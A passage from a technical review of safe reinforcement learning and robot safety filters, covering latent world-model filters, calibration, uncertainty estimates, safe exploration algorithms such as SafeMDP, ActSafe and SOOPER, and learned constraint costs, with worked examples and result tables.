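For rice, they kept the model unchanged and adjusted the predicted spill probability at which the robot refuses to pour. They set this threshold by *conformal calibration* on the 50 recorded spills, so that it should let through at most about 12% of the action sequences that cause spills, provided new pours resemble the recorded ones. The resulting threshold was 2% for the camera-only system and 24% for the system with touch.

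| Pours the system allowed, out of 50 | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle, where pouring spills rice | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle, where pouring is harmless | 18% | 60% |

Calibration made the two systems equally safe but not equally useful. The camera-only system allowed nearly the same share of pours from full and empty bottles, as one would expect if it can't tell them apart. Changing the threshold wouldn't help in that case, because the filter could allow more harmless pours only by allowing more spills.

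### Facts that the encoder discards

An encoder can also lose information that the camera images clearly show. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze. Each episode has a block somewhere in the maze. The encoder receives the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive images that show the block.

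The test used 600 generated pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of the block, chosen so that the same push is safe in one scene and leads to a collision in the other. The world model's latent states for the two scenes were almost identical. A filter trained on these states made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. This can happen because the training objective mainly rewards the encoder for latent states whose successors are easy to predict, and an encoder can produce such states without recording the block.

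Mootz and colleagues also apply the merging test to recorded data to measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse because of such losses. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, and define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose 40 safe actions lie in cells with no unsafe action and 60 lie in cells with at least one. The overlap is then 60%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 60 of those safe actions to reject every recorded unsafe action.

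They compared three ways to build the filter and calibrated each to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| State that the filter uses | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Block collisions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The same, with safety labels added to the world model's training | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
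| Output of a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The third column of results shows a weakness in calibration. All three filters met the 2% target, but the target is an average over every kind of danger. On the planner's latent state, the filter detected most collisions with walls but let through many with the block.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The filter with its own encoder reduced collisions to 7% of episodes, and the planner still reached 72% of its goals. The other two filters allowed slightly fewer collisions, mainly because they stopped the ball so often. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random pushes, which may differ from the pushes a planner proposes.

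The overlap also depends on how finely one divides the latent space. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to 84–86% for the planner's latent state and 37% for the separate encoder. The ranking stayed the same, but the numbers are useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can do better than the overlap suggests because it may treat actions within a cell differently.

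### A perfect model of the wrong variables

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that checking a world model's predictions can completely fail to reveal missing information. In its example, the encoder keeps only the first of two variables, x₁ and x₂. The system is unsafe when 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ falls below zero, but the filter has access only to x₁ and uses 1 − x₁ as its safety score.

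Suppose x₁ stays at 0.5, so the filter always reports a score of 0.5. Meanwhile x₂ changes at the rate x₁ − a·x₂, and starts at 0.8 or less. What happens depends on the constant a:

- If a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8. The true score is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the system is safe.
- If a = 0.4, x₂ approaches 1.25. The true score falls to about −0.13, so the system becomes unsafe.
- If a is negative, x₂ can grow without limit, and the true score falls without limit too.

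In every case the latent model predicts x₁ perfectly. When a is negative, a safe run and an unsafe run can produce identical latent states and actions, so no monitor that uses only these can distinguish them. When a is 0.8, the designer can repair the filter by subtracting 0.4 from its score. Mootz and colleagues call this correction the *fiber defect*, the largest possible drop in true safety between situations that share a latent state.

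For linear systems, the question has a nearly complete answer under some technical conditions. A finite correction exists exactly when safety doesn't depend on any hidden variable that can grow by itself. A hidden variable that dies away is harmless apart from the drawbacks of the correction.

A cart balancing a pole is a physical example. The pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position, so a model of the pole alone can be exact. In two simulated runs with identical latent histories, the carts rolled off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0 seconds.

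Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 small encoders for this cart, half of them with an extra training target that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The extra target cut the median estimated fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03. With it, 29 of 30 encoders left some region that the estimated bound would count as safe, while none of the 29 usable encoders without it did. The latent model's error did not reveal this difference, and was on average slightly larger for the better encoders. These results are estimates from samples, not guarantees. Nearly all of the encoders still kept the cart on the track in the test runs.

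Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little in the maze, but an extra target worked very well in the cart experiment. The cart's encoders had an easier task because they received the true state instead of images, and their target was the exact quantity that safety depends on, weighted ten times as heavily as the other loss terms. It is still unclear which of these differences matters most.

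### Constraints chosen while the robot is running

The filters described so far each learn one fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets a user choose what to avoid at run time by supplying an image of it, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of a table. The filter encodes this image and treats latent states that are similar enough to the encoding as failures. During training, random recorded images serve as the constraint, so a single filter learns to avoid many different outcomes.

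Similarity between raw latent states turned out to be a poor measure of how close the robot is to failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network, the *projector*, that converts latent states so that their similarity matches a label such as the distance between two positions. On the simulated car, over 50 constraint images, the filter classified states with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 94.2%, compared with 75.5% without the projector. A latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle reached 96.5% on that obstacle, so handling different constraints reduced accuracy only slightly.

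The projector keeps the car's position and drops its heading. Position alone shows whether the car is in the failure set, but not whether it can still turn away. When the filter used projected states for both the car and the constraint, its fallback policy avoided failure from only 50.4% of safe starts. This rose to 92.4% when the filter took the full latent states as input and used the projector only to define failure. AlwaysSafe also needed two representations.

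In 30 test sequences with different constraint images, a real robot arm swept small objects across a table, and the filter nearly always kept them out of the forbidden region. The filter can adapt only to images like those in its training data, and the projector needs detailed labels.

### Facts that matter only off the usual path

Training can also make a fact redundant. In the maze described at the start, agents stopped using a colour signal because their fixed paths revealed the colour. Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. To define it, they call a representation *Markov* if it is model-irrelevant, the strictest of the five types in the section on merging, and *π-Markov* if it meets the same condition for the states and actions that occur under a policy π.

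A π-Markov representation provably never needs more variables than the smallest Markov one, and sometimes needs fewer. A policy that always stays put needs no variables, since nothing changes. In the maze, the smallest Markov representation contains the location and the signal, but under the best policy the location alone is π-Markov after the first move.

This matters for safety because a careful policy visits few states. Suppose a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared always approaches obstacles gently, travelling at 10 metres per second when it is 30 metres away. Each distance then corresponds to one speed, so a network that keeps only the distance predicts everything correctly. If a downhill stretch brings the car to the same point at 17 metres per second, it needs 29 metres to stop and must brake hard immediately, but the network brakes gently as usual. A safe policy exists,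 and the car's sensors measure its speed, but the learned state omits it.

More varied data help with this problem but do not guarantee that an encoder keeps what matters for safety. The world model whose encoder dropped the block in the ball's maze had learned from random actions.

### Predictions outside the training data

Even a latent state with all the right information is of little use if the dynamics model predicts its changes badly. The Skittles filter was trained only on red bags on a wooden table. It also worked with green and purple bags and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handles similar-looking bags well, but the dynamics model still predicts that they will move like a Skittles bag.

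Errors of this kind can make a filter too cautious or too confident. When the simulated car's training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows overconfidence, the more dangerous error. Its world model had never been trained on a car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model predicted such a drive, the car jumped to a safe place in the predicted images, so a filter trained on these predictions would learn that the drive was safe.

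UNISafe addresses this by adding a measure of the model's uncertainty due to limited data to the state. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state. Their predictions agree where training data are plentiful and tend to diverge where data are missing. The filter treats disagreement above a threshold as a failure, alongside the failures the classifier detects. The safety Bellman equation then works as before, and the fallback policy steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

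The measure has to cover the step as well as its result, because the state predicted after the car's impossible jump looks ordinary. In a test with no failures in the training data, a detector that checked only whether the predicted state was familiar identified 56% of unsafe states. A detector that checked the state and action together identified 87%, and UNISafe identified 95%.

The measure also shouldn't count ordinary randomness. A coin toss is unpredictable, but networks trained on many tosses all predict even odds. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with a version that doesn't separate randomness from ignorance. They tested both from 1,000 starting positions in a simulated task where an arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

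| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, randomness not separated | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe removed half of the failures but replaced far more of the robot's actions. When a real robot arm replayed 50 action sequences that had originally toppled a Jenga tower, UNISafe also prevented more collapses than the plain latent filter.

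Seo and colleagues set the filter's threshold by conformal calibration on held-out recordings, which limits how often the filter flags familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that it will flag unfamiliar ones. In the test without recorded failures, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery patch where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks disagreed little everywhere, because the images and actions resembled the training data. UNISafe and the other latent filters in the comparison let the car hit an obstacle.

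At each step, Cao and Bansal's filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. The difference is the prediction error. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that region. Until it has collected enough errors, it uses the maximum radius. On the slippery patch, the errors grew, the region expanded and the filter turned the car away in time. They report fewer failures than with earlier latent filters in simulated and real tasks, with the robot still completing its work.

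Their guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but doesn't directly limit collisions. It also covers only errors that appear in the latent state. In the example with the hidden variable x₂, the prediction error is always zero, so the region would never grow, no matter how unsafe the system became.

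## How far can an agent explore without causing a failure?

Shields and AlwaysSafe rely on a designer-supplied model of the danger, and the latent filters in the last section learn from recorded failures. When the agent has neither a model nor recorded failures, it has to learn which states are unsafe while it acts. How much it can learn without failing depends on how much it can infer about other states from visiting one, which the state representation determines.

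### Why exploration needs a safe start

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor of closed doors. Some of them hide a pit, and the only way to learn what is behind a door is to walk through it. Any door might hide a pit, so an agent that must never fall can't walk through any of them.

*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) makes the same point about a linear system with unknown coefficients, where no first action is safe for every possible value of the coefficients. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a related result. Suppose the agent starts with a set of actions it knows are safe, and even perfect knowledge of those actions would not show that any other action is safe. An agent that guarantees safety in every round can then never leave the set. If the best action in the set earns 1 and the best safe action outside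 it earns 3, the agent earns at least 2 less than it could in every round, however long it runs.

The agent therefore needs a *safe seed*, a set of states or policies that the designer knows in advance to be safe. It also needs a reason to think that what it learns in one state holds in another. The representation supplies that reason if states with similar descriptions are similarly safe.

Spare budget can partly replace this second requirement. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) reports that methods with a safe fallback action generally assume that the fallback stays under the cost limit by a known amount and that a single step can do only limited damage. Suppose the average cost per step may be at most 0.1, the fallback costs 0.05, and no action costs more than 1. The agent can try an unknown action on 5% of steps, since the average cost is then at most 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975.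 This doesn't work when no failure is allowed, because there is no spare budget.

### Keeping a way back

Many exploration methods send the agent to states it has rarely visited. Their guarantees assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Real machines break this assumption. For example, a crashed helicopter can't return to the states it was in before the crash. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore restricts exploration to policies that preserve the agent's ability to return.

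In their definition, the agent starts from a home state and explores until someone recalls it at a random time. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy then brings the agent home with probability at least δ. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so the probability of returning is averaged over its *belief*, a probability distribution over possible environments.

Requiring that an agent be able to return is stricter than requiring it to stay in the viable set, since it may be unable to return from a viable state. A rover on the flat floor of a steep-walled crater may avoid failure forever, but it can't learn anything more about the rest of the terrain.

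The return policy has to work even though the agent doesn't know which environment is the real one. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the way home from a certain state is up in one possible environment and left in the other. The two environments are equally likely, so the agent doesn't know which way to go. It has the same problem as the agent at the two junctions, except that it is unsure about its environment instead of its location.

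Averaging the possible environments into one can also hide the danger. Suppose a crater's only exit is a gate that is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying would always get out, but in reality it has only a 50% chance of getting out.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula in the agent's return path. To get home, the agent must pass through one literal from each clause, and each step succeeds only if that literal is true. The agent believes that every assignment of truth values is equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

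Their algorithm instead uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the averaged model but adds a penalty for every uncertain transition, and they prove that the resulting estimate never overstates the chance of returning. The algorithm first finds the best policy for returning from every state. It then solves a constrained MDP that maximises exploration while keeping the estimated chance of return above δ.

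For the gate, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt. If v is the estimated chance of getting home, then v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v, so v = 0, while the true chance is 0.5. The estimate is safe but far too pessimistic. Halving the penalty would give the correct value, v = 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel also found that the penalty was about twice as large as it needed to be in their grid worlds.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated rover in a 2 × 1 kilometre area of Mars, with heights from satellite data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter places it couldn't leave. The table shows how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

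| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted explorer learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. An explorer that had to keep a 98% chance of return in the averaged model learned just as little. No policy met a requirement of 100%, so this method can't guarantee a return on real terrain. The guarantee greatly reduces exploration even between 70% and 90%.

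### Certifying a state before visiting it

The rover's belief covers the whole environment. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and has to learn only which states are safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must stay above a threshold h. The agent can take noisy measurements of r at its current state.

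The SafeMDP algorithm models r with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best estimate and an uncertainty for every state, including unvisited ones. The uncertainty grows with distance from past measurements. The algorithm also uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, which means that two states at distance d can differ in safety by at most L × d.

The algorithm starts from a safe seed whose states are connected by safe paths, and repeats these steps:

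1. Use the measurements so far to compute a lower bound on the safety of every state.
2. Certify a state s as safe if an already accepted state s′ has a lower bound of at least h + L × d(s, s′).
3. Accept a certified state only if the agent can reach it in one step from the accepted states and can return to them through certified states.
4. Among the accepted states where a good measurement could certify new ones, pick the most uncertain.
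5. Travel there by the shortest safe path and take a measurement.

SafeMDP's third step serves the same purpose as the chance of return in Moldovan and Abbeel's method. Without this step, the rover could enter a crater where every square is safe but be unable to leave.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that the agent never visits an unsafe state, with a probability that the designer can set arbitrarily close to 1. They also prove that after finitely many measurements the agent has found every state that any algorithm could certify as safe from the same seed with measurements of a given accuracy. The proof assumes that r is as smooth as the Gaussian process assumes.

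SafeMDP was tested on a 120 × 70 metre area of Mars with a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. Each state was a square metre. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees, which allows a climb of about 47 centimetres per step. A slope may be safe to go down but unsafe to go up, so the algorithm assigned a safety value to each move between squares.

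| Explorer | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds |
| Any uncertain safe move, with no preference for moves that expand the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No requirement to return | Soon got stuck |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move |

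In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, because the theoretical ones make the rover very cautious. With the narrower intervals, if the Gaussian process is accurate, the true safety of a single move is below the estimated lower bound about 8% of the time. They also tuned the model to the terrain. The result is evidence that the method explores well on this map, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these settings.

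### How the distance measure limits exploration

The representation matters in the second step of SafeMDP. A state's margin is the amount by which its safety exceeds the threshold. If the seed has a margin of 0.5 and safety can change by at most 0.2 per cell, the agent can certify two cells in each direction, because the margin is at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 two cells away but could be −0.1 three cells away. If safety can change by at most 0.1 per cell, the agent can certify five cells in each direction.

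After the agent visits the new cells, it can certify more from there. Suppose it explores a corridor of safe cells and measures each cell's margin exactly.

| Cell | 0 (seed) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With a limit of 0.1 per cell, the agent explores the whole corridor. With a limit of 0.2, it reaches cell 4 and stops there permanently, because the margin of 0.15 there is too small to certify cell 5 and no earlier measurement certifies it either. Both limits are correct for this corridor, since no two neighbours differ by more than 0.1, but the looser one keeps the agent out of three safe cells.

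If the assumed limit on how much safety can change per cell is too low, the agent may certify unsafe cells. For example, if the designer assumes a limit of 0.1 but the true limit is 0.2, an agent starting from a seed with a margin of 0.5 certifies cells up to five away, even though the margin may already be −0.1 at the third.

The distance between two states comes from their representation, so a poor representation can make any choice of L useless or wrong. There are two extremes:

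- *Every pair of states is equally far apart.* This happens if each state is just an arbitrary label. If there is a single unsafe state, L must be large enough to cover the drop from every safe state to that one. No measurement can then certify any other state, and the agent can't leave the seed. This is the corridor of doors.
- *A safe and an unsafe state have the same description.* Their distance is then zero, and no value of L is correct. If an agent found that turning left at junction B was safe, it would conclude that turning left at A was safe too, and fall into the pit.

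Compressing the state can cause the second problem. *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning on Dynamical Systems* (2020) maps a large state to a few safety features and notes that states with different levels of safety can end up with the same features. Its method therefore estimates the probability that a set of features is safe and accepts the set if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The agent can then use the compressed state, but a threshold below 1 doesn't guarantee that it will avoid failures.

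The time needed to update a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, updates only the states within a fixed radius λ of each new measurement, so the time per update doesn't grow with the amount of data. The algorithm needs a safe seed, known transitions and a known L, but no further assumption about the smoothness of the safety function.

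The average includes measurements from up to λ away, which can differ from the true value by L × λ, and more data don't reduce this error. With L = 0.1 per cell and λ = 2 cells, the uncertainty never falls below 0.2, so an agent would struggle to certify anything from cell 4 in the corridor above. A smaller radius reduces the error but needs more measurements. Murali and colleagues report that, in tests on grid worlds and Martian terrain data, CoLSafe-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process method, in much less time and without a violation.

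### When the agent doesn't know what its actions do

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP assume that the agent knows its transitions and has finitely many states. More recent methods learn the transitions of continuous systems, but they still need a starting point. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual requirements that the designer supply a rough model with a known limit on its error and that at least one policy be safe under every model within that limit.

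*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a set of models consistent with its data. The agent considers only policies that are safe under every model in the set, and among these it picks one whose trajectory would be informative under one of the models. If the trajectory goes as planned, the agent collects the informative data. If it doesn't, the agent learns that the model it planned with was wrong.

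*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to sets of policies. Its safe seed is a set of policies whose expected cost is within the budget. A new policy joins the set if the worst-case cost of a policy already in it, plus the most that switching to the new one could add, is still within the budget. If the budget is 10 and a safe policy has a worst-case cost of 7, policies that could add at most 3 are also safe. If more data lowers that worst case to 6, policies that could add up to 4 become safe. *ActSafe* uses the similarity between policies the way SafeMDP uses the distance between cells.

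ActSafe first runs the policies it is most uncertain about and then maximises reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy has an expected cost within the budget and the agent ends up close to the best policy it could reach by expanding its set of safe policies a given number of times.

On simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe with a Gaussian process incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used its best estimate instead of the worst case did incur safety costs, but it got more reward on the pendulum.

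For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks, which provide no safe policy before training. The agent therefore began with 200,000 warm-up steps in which violations were not penalized. After that, ActSafe still violated the constraints, but much less than earlier methods. The warm-up supplied under 5% of the data, but an agent that must never fail would need to get that data another way, such as from a simulator or a human operator.

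Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data as that source. Their algorithm, SOOPER, follows its own learned policy and switches to the cautious one when the total cost could exceed the budget. It calculates this total by adding the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty where the model is uncertain. For example, ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 3. If the estimate is 5, the total is 8 and the agent takes the action. If the estimate is 8, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over.

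As in Sauté RL, the agent's behaviour depends on the cost so far as well as on the physical state. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks, so the agent can go further before handing over to the cautious policy. In simulated training, an episode ends at the handover, and the agent receives the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers only where it can earn more than the cautious policy would.

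Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the safety budget on average in every episode with high probability, and that its performance approaches the best possible. The proof assumes that the cautious policy incurs no more safety cost than the optimal one from every state, a strong assumption for a policy from a simulator. In five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had trained on slightly different dynamics, SOOPER satisfied the constraints throughout. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER stayed within the constraint and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward.

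*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* expands a filter instead of a set of policies. The filter allows more actions as the learned model becomes accurate over a larger region. On a cart-pole task, the agent failed at most once per training run. On that task and on a walking robot with a 17-dimensional state, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on the cart-pole task and similar to that of PPO with a Lagrange penalty on the walking robot. An agent that ignored safety earned a higher return on both.

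### Learning a distance to failure

Most deep reinforcement learning has no safe seed and no known limit on how fast safety can change, so agents learn about failures by failing, and the practical aim is to reduce the number of failures. Penalties alone can work badly because an agent that fails often early in training may learn that everything is dangerous and stop exploring.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* using Island Navigation, a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. The agent sees an image of the whole grid. They made four versions of the island so that the agent couldn't memorise a route, and trained DQN agents with and without the true distance to the nearest water as an extra input.

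The agent without this input learned low values for all squares. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended. The agent with the input learned low values for squares beside the water and high values for squares three steps away. It explored more of the island and found the best policy.

The image already shows where the water is, so the distance adds no information, and both agents can express the same policies. They differ in what they learn, because the distance input groups squares that are equally close to danger. The agent that receives it learns from one fall about all squares at the same distance. This input serves the same purpose as the distance measure in SafeMDP, but without a guarantee.

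In realistic tasks, nobody supplies the distance. Mani and colleagues train a *steps-to-cost model* to estimate it in the following way:

1. After each episode, label every state with the number of steps until the agent next reached an unsafe state. If it reached none, use a maximum such as 40 or 80 steps.
2. Train a network to predict the label from the state. It outputs a probability for each range of four steps, so a maximum of 80 gives 20 numbers.
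3. Add these numbers to the agent's input, and continue to train both the policy and the network.

The network learns from recent data as well as data from the current policy, which gives it a wider range of states. In one test, this worked better than using only the current policy's data. Replacing the distribution with a single estimate of the chance of failure under the current policy brought no improvement, probably because the baseline algorithm already computes that estimate.

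The method, SRPL, works with any algorithm. The table shows averages over five training runs for four algorithms, each without and then with the extra input. The three tasks, in order, are turning a pen in a simulated robot hand without dropping it, driving through traffic, and Point Goal from the section on budgets.

| Algorithm | Pen: drops in training | Pen: return | Driving: success rate | Driving: total cost in training | Point Goal: return |
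|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | 4,154 → 7,176 | 9% → 47% | 2,715 → 1,997 | 6.3 → 11.6 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange penalty | 6,629 → 5,311 | 4,809 → 5,963 | 8% → 12% | 2,471 → 2,001 | 3.0 → 7.3 |
| Sauté RL | 9,100 → 6,316 | 3,831 → 4,094 | 8% → 15% | 10,170 → 8,682 | 3.6 → 4.5 |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 7,893 → 8,800 | 22% → 53% | 2,966 → 2,889 | 7.5 → 10.5 |

Every number improved, but the runs varied widely. For example, CPO's success rate with the extra input was 47%, with a standard deviation of 34 points. The agents still dropped the pen thousands of times. Mani and colleagues had set the limit at one drop per ten episodes because agents with a limit of zero learned nothing about the task.

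Sauté RL did badly on the pen and in traffic because the variable it adds to the state, the remaining budget, changes only when a cost occurs. If the first cost is already the failure, the variable has the same value in every state before it, so the agent can't use it to tell that failure is near. The estimated distance to failure does change as the agent approaches failure. On Point Goal, where an episode may include some cost, Sauté RL was among the best at limiting cost.

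The extra input helped more when the agent's sensors were harder to interpret. On Point Goal with a laser scanner, CPO's return rose from 6.5 to 11.6 and its cost per 100 steps fell from 1.61 to 1.49. With depth images, return rose from 3.8 to 9.4 and cost fell from 1.91 to 1.66. With colour images, return rose from 2.5 to 8.1 and cost fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Mani and colleagues describe the fall in cost as 20 to 30%, but these percentages match the fall in the excess over 1 per 100 steps. The total cost fell by 7 to 15%.

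The learned estimate also transferred between tasks. Mani and colleagues trained the network on a task with buttons to press and used it unchanged on Point Goal, where it sped up learning. Training a new network on Point Goal gave a better final result, since the hazards are arranged differently there. Continuing to train the transferred network matched that result and satisfied the constraint sooner.

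The estimate reflects how past policies fared from a state, not whether the state is viable. If the agent always turned away from a cliff edge, the edge gets a high number of steps to failure and looks safe. If it drove recklessly on a good road, the road looks dangerous. Mani and colleagues also point out that at the start of a long one-way track that ends in a pit, failure is certain but many steps away, so the network rates the state as safe. Elimination would remove that state from the viable set.

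Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning (2024), which preceded SRPL, also builds safety into the representation. According to *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), this method trains the state representation to be consistent with the environment's transitions and with feasibility, which concerns whether the agent can still meet its constraint. SRPL instead leaves the original state unchanged and adds an explicit estimate beside it.

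*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) learns a safety variable from recorded demonstrations of many tasks. A network computes the variable from the last several states, so unlike the steps-to-cost estimate, it can include information missing from the current state, such as the position of an object that has moved out of view. Training raises the probability of the safe recorded actions given this variable and lowers that of the unsafe ones. The unsafe recordings matter because a model trained only on safe behaviour may assign high probability to dangerous actions it has never seen. In robot grasping tasks based on the game Operation, SAFER succeeded more often and had fewer violations than methods that learned only from good examples.

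An agent can also learn a safety policy before it explores. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) found that a measure of distance to the states that end an episode was crucial to this approach. Most of the remaining failures happened in parts of the state space where the safety policy had received too little training before exploration began.

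## When can the constraints themselves be learned?

An agent can avoid every failure during training and still have a poor idea of which situations are dangerous. Some agents learn the constraint from their own measurements, and others learn it from an expert who already obeys it. Both approaches have limits that more data can't remove, and some of these limits come from the state representation.

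### Costs that are linear in known features

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study an agent that must keep the cost of every single step at or below a limit τ. They assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features,

c(s, a) = w · φ(s, a),

where φ(s, a) is a list of d numbers that describe the state and the action, and w is a list of d weights that the agent doesn't know. Rewards and transition probabilities must be linear in the same features. The agent also knows one safe action in every state and the cost of that action.

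In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It fits the weights to the noisy costs measured so far and computes a confidence region that contains the true weights with high probability.
2. For each action, it finds the highest cost that any weights in the region would give.
3. It keeps only the actions whose highest cost is at most τ. The known safe action always passes.
4. Among these, it picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate of long-run reward.

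If the true weights are in the confidence region, the agent never exceeds the limit. The price is in reward. *Regret* is the total reward that the agent loses over all episodes compared with the best safe policy. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Amani and colleagues bound it by

κ √(d³H³T), with κ = 2H / (τ − τ₀) + 1.

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, T is the total number of steps, and τ₀ is the highest cost among the known safe actions. The regret grows at most as the square root of T, so with 100 times as many steps, the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth. Apart from κ, the bound is the same as for a comparable algorithm that ignores safety. With ten steps per episode, κ is 41 if the known actions stay 0.5 below the cost limit and 201 if they stay 0.1 below it.

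The agent also needs a way to test new actions gradually. Suppose there are two actions, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the agent knows that the first is safe. Taking the first action reveals only the first weight, so the agent may never try the second, even if it is safe and gives more reward. Amani and colleagues therefore assume that, for every action, there are intermediate actions whose features lie on the line between its features and those of the safe action. A second version of their algorithm replaces this assumption with randomisation, so the agent could take the second action 10% of the time and the first otherwise. But the limit then applies only to the expected cost of each step, and a single action can exceed it.

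### When the features don't fit

The safety guarantee depends on the cost being exactly linear in the features. Suppose a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared is 30 metres from an obstacle and chooses a speed v. The cost is its stopping distance, v²/10, which may be at most 30 metres. If the features are only the constant 1 and the speed v, the cost is not linear in them, so the guarantee does not apply.

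Suppose the agent has measured costs of 0 and 10 metres at speeds of 0 and 10 metres per second. A straight line through these points predicts a cost of v metres, so the agent concludes that it may drive at 30 metres per second, where it would need 90 metres to stop. More measurements at the same two speeds only make it more confident in the wrong line. If the designer adds v² as a third feature, the cost is exactly linear in the features and the guarantee holds again.

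Merging junctions A and B causes the same failure, because no weights can then give a left turn different costs at the two junctions.

### Paying for an unknown safe action

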